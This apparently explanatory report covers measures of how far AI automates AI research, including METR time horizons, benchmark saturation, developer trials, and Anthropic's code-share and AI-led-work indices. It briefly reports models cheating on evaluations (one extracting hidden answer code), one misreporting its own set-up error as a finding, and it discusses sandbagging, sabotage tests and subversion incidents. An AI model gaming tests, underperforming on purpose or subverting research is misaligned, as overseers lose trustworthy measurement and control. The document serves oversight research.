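# Leading and lagging indicators of the automation of AI research, and the time left to intervene

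## What is the automation of AI research, and when is a measure of it leading or lagging?

AI research automation, which papers on the subject often abbreviate to AIRDA, is the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use those models to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next ones. Some measures of this automation, chiefly benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), show what AI could soon take over. Others, such as how staff spend their time or the share of research that AI leads, show what it has already taken over.

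*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It gives two reasons for concern about automating AI research. If AI speeds up the research, everyone from engineers to legislators has less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. And as AI does more of the work, people understand and control less of it. The participants disagreed widely about how much research would speed up and how much understanding and control people would lose. Some expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and others expected a plateau. Some observers see the use of AI tools as no stranger than the earlier move from machine code to modern programming languages. But the participants broadly agreed that the extreme cases are possible and warrant preparation now.

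### The work, and how much of it AI does

An AI research project begins with an idea, such as a change to the training method that might improve a model. Researchers choose which ideas to test, then design the experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. They run the experiments, often across many machines that somebody has to monitor for failures, and analyse the results, which give them new ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into these four stages, roughly following *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), for which Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their jobs.

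Owen's interviewees thought coding and debugging were the easiest parts of AI research to automate, and high-level planning and analyzing results the hardest. Planning took little of their time, but a project's productivity depended on it. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation. Less than two years later, AI had already gone somewhat further than implementation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a study, published in April 2026, of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Agents running on Anthropic's model Claude designed every experiment. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic reports that Claude remains well behind people at choosing goals.

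"Automation" therefore covers a wide range. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, splits the work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is an occasional convenience, for looking something up or polishing a text.
- 2: AI assists. It speeds up parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything.
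- 3: AI collaborates, doing large chunks under close human direction.
- 4: AI leads. It completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves.
- 5: AI works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

A coding assistant that suggests a few lines at a time is around level 2, and an agent that turns a vague bug report into a working fix is at level 4. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are subjective and that a list built from human workflows could miss progress entirely if future AI systems make it by other routes.

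A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence defines full automation for the whole field rather than a single task. AI research would count as fully automated if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff and its technical progress slowed by less than 25%. The author admits that this threshold is arbitrary and adds milestones on either side of it. At "adequacy", AI systems left alone can make at least some progress. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed it up. The author argues that adequacy will be hard to spot because no company would hand its research to systems that could only just manage it, so the date it is reached may never be known.

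### From a new ability to an effect on the world

Several things must happen after a model gains an ability before it affects the outside world, and each has its own measures.

1. A model becomes able to do a research task. One measure is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR, an evaluator of AI models, tracks: the length of task, in human expert hours, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.
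2. Staff adopt the model for that task. The share of new code that AI writes gives an idea of this. At Anthropic it passed 80% by May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025.
3. AI takes over the work in practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much research AI performs, built on Epoch AI's scale. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, against under 1% in February, and was fully autonomous in none of it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site.
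4. Progress accelerates. Acceleration is the rate of AI progress now, divided by its rate in an earlier reference period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) arrived at a figure of roughly 2, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, for the period since October 2025. The figures come by way of Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors).
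5. Effects reach the outside world. A count of the serious software flaws that a new model uncovers is one measure. Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand in the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

The order of these events is not strict. Faster progress produces better models, which can do more tasks, so the fourth event contributes to the first. The third and fourth can also overlap. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected, among other things, that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

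Each event can also happen without leading to the next. Uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, and it need not speed up AI progress by the same factor. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives the example of a company whose staff in effect work five times faster. Its models do not necessarily improve five times faster, because labour is only one input. Staff may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Computing power is then the bottleneck, the input or task that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the rest becomes.

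The last step is just as uncertain. Toner and colleagues report that some workshop participants expected AI that excels at AI research to excel at most other things too. If they are right, the acceleration might go on in secret, with few visible effects until they were suddenly very large. Others thought it would need fresh data and slow trial and error in each new field. If so, large effects outside the companies would lag behind automation inside them, and governments could use that time.

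### Leading or lagging, but relative to what?

The terms "leading" and "lagging" come from business-cycle economics, where researchers sort statistics by whether they change direction before, with or after the economy as a whole. Building permits tend to fall before a recession begins, while the average length of unemployment often keeps rising after one ends.

A leading indicator changes before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same measure can therefore be either, depending on the event. In the debate about AI research, the event is usually the third on the list above, the point at which AI takes over the work in practice. Benchmark scores lead that event "because capabilities precede adoption", as Toner and colleagues put it, and information on how companies use AI lags it. But if the event is harm in the outside world, the share of research led by AI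 becomes a leading indicator, because it may rise well before anyone outside is affected.

Benchmarks can also be either leading or lagging indicators. A benchmark score measures what a model can do, so it leads automation. The rate at which scores rise measures how fast AI is progressing. That rate increases only once progress has sped up, so it lags acceleration.

A made-up example shows how long that lag can be. A capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has been rising by 10 points a year when, on 1 January, the underlying rate of progress doubles to 20. The index is only 2.5 points above its old trend by the end of March, and 5 points above it by the end of June. If individual models normally scatter by about 3 points around the trend, an analyst in April has little evidence that progress doubled in speed three months earlier. Companies also tend to use new models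 internally before they release them, so an analyst who sees only released models has to wait even longer.

Employment figures are harder to classify as leading or lagging. A company that stops hiring junior engineers and looks for research scientists instead may be preparing for automation it expects soon, which would make its hiring a leading indicator. But Toner and colleagues note that if AI takes over the work quickly, the company could sideline its staff well before it changes whom it hires and fires, and employment figures would then lag. Outsiders may be able to tell which is happening only in hindsight.

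### Fourteen metrics and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues published the most systematic proposal for measuring the automation of AI research in March 2026. They argue that existing data consists mainly of benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens inside companies and do not show the consequences of automation. They propose tracking the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress (including whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research), and what they call the oversight gap.

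Oversight here means that someone understands the research process and exercises informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Capacity for oversight is different from oversight itself, because a company may have the experts and monitoring tools but still skip the review to save time or money.

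Automation could widen or narrow the oversight gap. AI agents leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would be unlikely to accept. But agents can produce more code and decisions than people have time to review, and researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes. The hours that automation frees could also go into making models more capable, which would further increase the need for oversight. The paper does not predict which effects will be larger, but it proposes 14 metrics that would help to find out.

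| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental: tests on AI systems | AI performance on research tasks; AI alone compared with humans and with mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance |
| Survey: questions to staff | Views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
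| Operational: records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work, by level of review; incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research |
| Organizational: structure, resources and rules | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing power as a share of research spending; lists of what AI systems may do without approval |

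Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions is not necessarily alarming by itself, and neither is a rise in defects in AI-generated work. Both at once would suggest that a company is relying on AI for its most consequential choices while the quality of AI's work declines.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their section on limitations that many of the 14 metrics are lagging indicators, which measure automation that has already occurred. By the time these metrics look worrying, "the window for potential interventions may have narrowed considerably". Benchmark scores on research tasks could serve as a leading indicator, but Chan and colleagues say that predicting real automation from them is imprecise. Test tasks tend to have clear goals and quick feedback, while much real research has neither, so a higher score indicates that automation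 is nearer but not how near.

The lag varies widely among these measures. A company can update its list of permissions on the day it changes them, but a defect in a scientific analysis may not be discovered until long after publication. Surveys are quick but can provide little information. METR concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February report was of little use for judging the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

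Lagging metrics can be misleading too. Computing power's share of research spending rises when AI replaces staff, but it also rises when a company pays for a bigger training run. The number of researchers can hold steady or even grow as automation advances, because researchers become more valuable when AI makes them more productive but cannot yet replace them. Still, lagging metrics have an advantage over benchmarks because they measure real work inside companies rather than performance on a test.

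The value of that advantage depends on how much time is left to use it. An intervention window is the period in which a given action can still change the outcome without unacceptable downsides. The response delay, which is the time people need to measure a change, report it, decide what to do and act, uses up part of that window. The measures most likely to change early enough to allow for this delay are the least reliable evidence that automation has arrived, and more reliable measures may not change until much of the window has passed.

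## What can benchmarks show in advance, and how well do they predict real automation?

How early benchmarks can warn of automation depends on how good a model has to be before researchers rely on it and how fast models are approaching that level. No benchmark measures the level required. The best-known measure of the speed is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours of human work.

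### How METR computes a time horizon

The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has five steps.

1. METR assembles a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can score the result.
2. It times people on the tasks. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of them under the same instructions as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, so attempts of 2 and 8 hours make it a 4-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it falls back on substitutes such as an expert's estimate.
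3. It gives the model six separate attempts at every task. Software and human reviewers then look for attempts in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the probability that the model completes it.
5. It reads the time horizon off the curve. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

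Let t be the length of a task, h the model's 50% horizon, and k a number that describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted probability of success is then

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

When t equals h, p is one half. For p to be 80%, (t/h)^k has to equal one quarter. If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If k is 0.5, which makes the curve shallower, the same model has an 80% horizon of 1 hour.

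The two readings also differ a lot in practice. In early 2026, when the best 50% horizons were about five hours or more, Chan and colleagues put the best 80% horizon at 1 hour and 10 minutes. The higher reliability level is often the relevant one for automation, because a researcher who has to find and redo half of a model's work may save little time. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

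A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't give it an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

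The human times also come from people who start each task without prior context. Someone who already knows the code would usually be faster, so METR compares a two-hour task with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Researchers at AI companies know their own code and experiments well, so a task that takes METR's contractors a day may take them much less time.

### Uncertain levels and a saturated suite

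The trend in time horizons is better established than their level. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from only a few attempts and leaves out the failed ones. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The time the horizon takes to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the error in human times were as large as the differences between individual people. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

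Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so every tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth in time horizons came from crossing this easy stretch, which current models passed long ago.

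In 2026 a bigger problem was saturation, which occurs when the best models solve so much of a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes its effect on different kinds of test. On an ordinary benchmark, scores bunch up below the maximum. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, and about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. METR's scale has no maximum, but locating the limit of a model's ability requires tasks that it fails. When few of those are left, the confidence interval widens.

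Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR forecaster Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

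In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as at least 16 hours, so the true horizon could be 17 hours or 70. METR had more than doubled the number of long tasks in the suite as recently as January.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and experienced programmers might have to leave their jobs to take part. METR therefore estimates the length of many long tasks instead of measuring it, which makes the upper end of the scale less certain.

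Cheating also made the horizon estimates less reliable. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. For much of 2026, the most widely used leading indicator could therefore show that new models were better than old ones, but not by how much.

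### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, describes a new suite with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) repeats reporting by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

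From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about six or seven months. When Lee wrote in April, it was unclear whether the apparent speed-up since then was real or a by-product of saturation. The November result makes saturation a less likely explanation, because the suite now contains much longer tasks. Estimated task lengths could still distort the new figure.

The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, a regular part of its own research, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that staff found none of the designs useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", against "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal reports that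 no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The accounts are hard to reconcile unless METR's bar is lower than practical usefulness. On either account, the models have improved a good deal in a year but still do not produce evaluations that METR would use.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing what to study and deciding whether a result means anything is more like these two tasks than like fixing a bug. Owen's interviewees expected AI to take over this work last.

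Training methods explain part of the difference. Companies improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check and is easy to apply when a program can do the checking. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the several measures of AI capability it examined, and those three mostly covered programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Automatically scored benchmarks therefore test the kind of work on which AI is improving fastest.

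### Tests of research itself

Benchmarks that specifically test AI research skills have existed since 2024. METR's RE-Bench consists of open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of past competitions from the data science site Kaggle, and its PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers. Chan and colleagues cited all three in March 2026 as evidence of at least some progress, but noted that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out generating and ranking ideas. METR's time-horizon suite now includes RE-Bench, but neither of the other two.

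METR has used newer tasks in its recent tests of research ability. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and ran five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning on a collection of rated arguments.

METR (2026) then evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on its speedrun performance and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR signed them off. METR made its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them almost seven weeks later, on 9 November.

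The speedrun is closer to real AI research than most benchmarks are, because companies want faster training methods. But it has a clear goal and quick feedback, which much real research lacks.

### From a trend to a lead time

Estimating advance notice from a time horizon requires some arithmetic and one large assumption. Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and AI could take over most research once the horizon reached 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks. That tenfold increase requires log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. It would take about 12 months if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and about 23 months if it doubled every 7 months.

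If automation instead needs a horizon of 1,600 hours, about ten working months, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, and the lead time is twice as long. The table also gives results for a starting point of 40 hours, close to the level in METR's November update.

| Horizon now | Horizon that automation needs | Doublings | Lead time at 3.6 months each | Lead time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
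| 16 hours | 160 hours | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 16 hours | 1,600 hours | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |
| 40 hours | 160 hours | 2.0 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 40 hours | 1,600 hours | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |

The lead time depends as much on the required length as on the trend. Analysts spend a lot of effort on whether the doubling time is nearer four months or seven, which changes the lead time by a factor of about two. In the example, a tenfold disagreement about the required length also changes it by a factor of about two when the horizon is 16 hours, and by more when the horizon is 40 hours. There is far less evidence about the required length than about the doubling time.

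Uncertainty about the starting point also widens the range of forecast dates. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings. Two analysts who started from opposite ends of it and agreed on everything else would forecast dates 13 months apart at the faster doubling time and 25 months apart at the slower one.

Cotra suggests that the required length could be quite short because longer projects are easier to divide among workers. A one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is nearly impossible to divide because each step depends on the one before. A project that takes one person a month can usually be divided, and a project of several years nearly always can. If this pattern held without exception, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the individual tasks.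 A 40-hour horizon would have to double only once to reach 80 hours, but agents would then succeed at 80-hour tasks only half the time.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a long project benefit from an understanding of the whole that task descriptions never capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to document far more than human teams do, so the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

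There may also be no task length that is sufficient. If AI can't lead research because it judges poorly which questions matter, a model could reach 1,600 hours on checkable tasks and still be unable to run a research programme. The trend would then predict only when engineering will be automated. The date for the rest of research would depend on progress on judgement tasks, which METR finds much less regular. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

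### Trials with developers

One way to test whether benchmark ability carries over to real work is to give people the tools and time them, as METR did in the first half of 2025. The models in that trial are long out of date, but its method and most surprising result still matter.

Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in large projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

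Leading models at the time could already complete tasks of about 40 minutes on METR's own suite, and an observer with only that figure would have expected some benefit. Developers who had used the tools for months misjudged even the direction of the effect, which is a reason for caution about staff surveys.

METR repeated the experiment with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, says the new data suggest that recent models do make developers materially faster. The experiment probably underestimated the speedup, because some developers did not want to work without AI on tasks they expected it to speed up, and so refused to take part or withheld those tasks. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once on different tasks, so time per task no longer measured their output. METR concluded that this design had become unreliable.

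METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes the pilot of a replacement. Everyone gets the same task, so nobody can hold back the work that suits AI best. Everyone also gets AI, with the model assigned at random. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

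That figure compares one model with another and does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also comes from one task with an easily measured goal, the kind on which AI is strongest. Even so, the newer model saved people nearly half their working time on an AI engineering task. This is evidence that benchmark gains in 2026 have had practical value for such tasks, and the 2025 trial is a poor guide to the present.

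### AI on the job

Passing a benchmark is a lower standard than doing the job, even when the benchmark uses real software. SWE-bench Verified gives models problems from real open-source projects and uses automated tests to decide whether they have solved each one. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of such projects reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed and would have rejected roughly half of them.

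Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and the planning of research projects. Reviewers score the output against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would still have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision.

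The failures often came from poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models, when the fault was in its own set-up. Agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard for employees. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so its tasks overlap only partly with those at a company like OpenAI, but they involve much of the planning and interpretation that other tests leave out.

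However, the average score can stay well below 100% while automation proceeds one task at a time, if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models master them. For the October round, Hong and colleagues removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Figures that OpenAI released in November looked more modest. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours.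 Success varied widely by type of work, and agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Both announcements can be true, since a system that can do some multi-day tasks under direction may still fail at about half of shorter tasks when it works alone.

A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours on OpenAI's real work. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's suite is about 40 hours, somewhere between 10 and 20 times as long. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, real work trails the benchmark by 12 to 16 months. The comparison is rough because the models may differ and the two organisations may estimate human time differently. OpenAI's researchers already know their systems, so a task that takes them three hours might take METR's contractors considerably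 longer, which would make the true gap smaller.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the gap higher, comparing horizons at 80% reliability using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. For the same models, the horizons Naam extrapolates from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

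Naam's figures deserve some caution because they depend on converting a capability index to hours and hardly cover Anthropic, which has released less detailed data and may be ahead. The 80% threshold also makes the result sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for instance because the request is unclear or a file is missing. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. Its measured horizon would then be tiny even if it did well on everything feasible. This matters less at the 50% threshold, where the gap is smaller but still large.

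### Too early or too late

An analyst who took METR's time horizon at face value would expect automation too soon, because the test is easier than the job in several ways. Test tasks have clear goals and require no knowledge of the company's code or earlier experiments. Automated scoring accepts work that a colleague would send back, and undetected cheating counts as success. The horizon is also measured at 50% reliability, a level at which someone would still have to check all the work.

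Forecasters have also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then led at about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

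By November, METR had used its new suite to estimate GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, near the top of Cotra's original January range and well short of the revised guess from March. Models released since then may have longer ones. The January forecast was too low because it relied mostly on a doubling time that no longer applied, and the March guess may have been too high because it relied on a single, very noisy measurement.

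Warnings also come too late when a test fails to show what a model can do. Once a benchmark saturates, an analyst who waits for a clear result may miss a jump in ability altogether. According to ErnestScribbler, METR's time horizons would be 28% to 47% longer if it counted failed human attempts, a difference of one or two months of progress at the current pace. METR also typically needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some releases entirely. If Cotra is right that long projects can be divided, a test that gives each task to a single agent would also underrate a company that runs large teams of them.

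A model might also hold back on purpose, which would be more troubling. METR warns that capable models may do this in evaluations, and it has improved the automated monitors it uses to look for deliberate underperformance. If a model succeeded, nobody could estimate from its score alone how much it had held back.

At present, the errors that make benchmarks signal automation too early seem to be larger than those that make them signal it too late. A gap of 10 to 20 times between benchmark and real work amounts to a year or more, while most of the known causes of delay amount to weeks or a few months. If the gap stayed constant, an analyst could correct for it by subtracting a year's progress from the benchmark. But it would shrink quickly if companies learned to give agents the background knowledge that their staff have, or found a way to train models on judgement. Real automation could then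 catch up with the benchmarks in much less than a year, and the benchmark scores would not show it.

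## What do measures of completed automation record?

If companies close the gap between benchmarks and real work, the first evidence will be in their own code histories, payrolls, accounts and agent logs. Measures built on these records lag automation by days to years.

Most of the measures in the table are among the 14 that Chan and colleagues propose. The delays are rough estimates of how long a change in working practice takes to affect each measure, not counting any delay in publishing the measure.

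| Measure | What it counts | Change that would signal automation | Delay | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI leads | Research tasks that AI mostly completes from a high-level request | A rise | Weeks, to collect and rate a sample | New kinds of task; a change of rater |
| Share of code AI writes | AI-written code as a share of all new code | A rise | Days | Extra code of little value |
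| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | Less coding, more directing and reviewing of AI | Weeks | New priorities; a different project phase |
| Staff surveys | Reported AI use and time saved | Larger reported gains | Days to weeks | Novelty; question wording |
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority | A fall | Months to years | Funding; the job market; strategy |
| Division of computing power | Computing for training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Internal use growing faster than customer use | Days to weeks | More efficient models; swings in demand |
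| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | A rise | Months | Bigger training runs; chip prices; waste |
| Permission lists | What AI may do, and with whose approval | Important actions no longer needing approval | None on paper | Reactions to an incident |
| Defects | Errors in AI's output, by level of review | More errors at the same level of review (a greater need for oversight) | Days to years | Better error detection |
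| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | More or worse incidents (a greater need for oversight) | Until discovery, if ever | Better monitoring; more agents |

Each measure can change for several reasons, so evaluators tend to combine them. METR did this when it examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal model results, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

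### The share of work that AI leads

IT之家 describes how Anthropic built the index it published in September 2026, which is based on a list of tasks and a rating for each. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned levels on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

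The share of work at level 4, where AI leads, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3, where AI collaborates.

The threshold may partly explain the size of the jump. If AI's part in many tasks grew steadily through the spring but stayed just short of level 4, the index would barely have moved. A small further improvement would then have brought all of those tasks to level 4 at once. The index could also stall for months while AI kept taking over more of each task.

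The rating method is also a weakness, because Anthropic's model grades the work of Anthropic's model. The grader relies largely on written records, so it may credit the agent with an idea that two researchers worked out in an unrecorded conversation. A constant bias would distort the measured level of automation more than the trend, but replacing the grader with a newer model could distort the trend as well. Chan and colleagues add that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company.

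A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, raises a more basic objection, which is that the fraction of work done by AI ignores how having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose staff carry out 100 tasks, and the company then adds 35 that nobody would have bothered with before agents. If AI leads all 35, it leads 26% of the work without having taken over any of the original 100. Anthropic's real figure surely includes some tasks that people used to lead, but the index alone can't show how many.

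The distinction between levels 3 and 4 still matters for oversight. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains the worry that AI which leads will also make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. A company could score high from thousands of routine tasks while people kept those decisions, or score modestly after handing them to AI.

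### The share of code that AI writes

Code share, the proportion of merged code that AI wrote, is the most widely quoted measure of automation and one of the easiest to collect. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also reports how much code each engineer merges, which stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024.

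The two figures suggest that much of Claude's code added to what people wrote rather than replacing it. For example, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all self-written, might now merge 800. If Claude writes 80% of those, the engineer still writes 160, more than before. At this volume, human-written code falls below its old level only once Claude's share passes 87.5%. The comparison is rough, because one figure covers the whole codebase in a single month and the other covers the typical engineer over a quarter. At least one employee had also written no code for about five months, which fits poorly with this inference.

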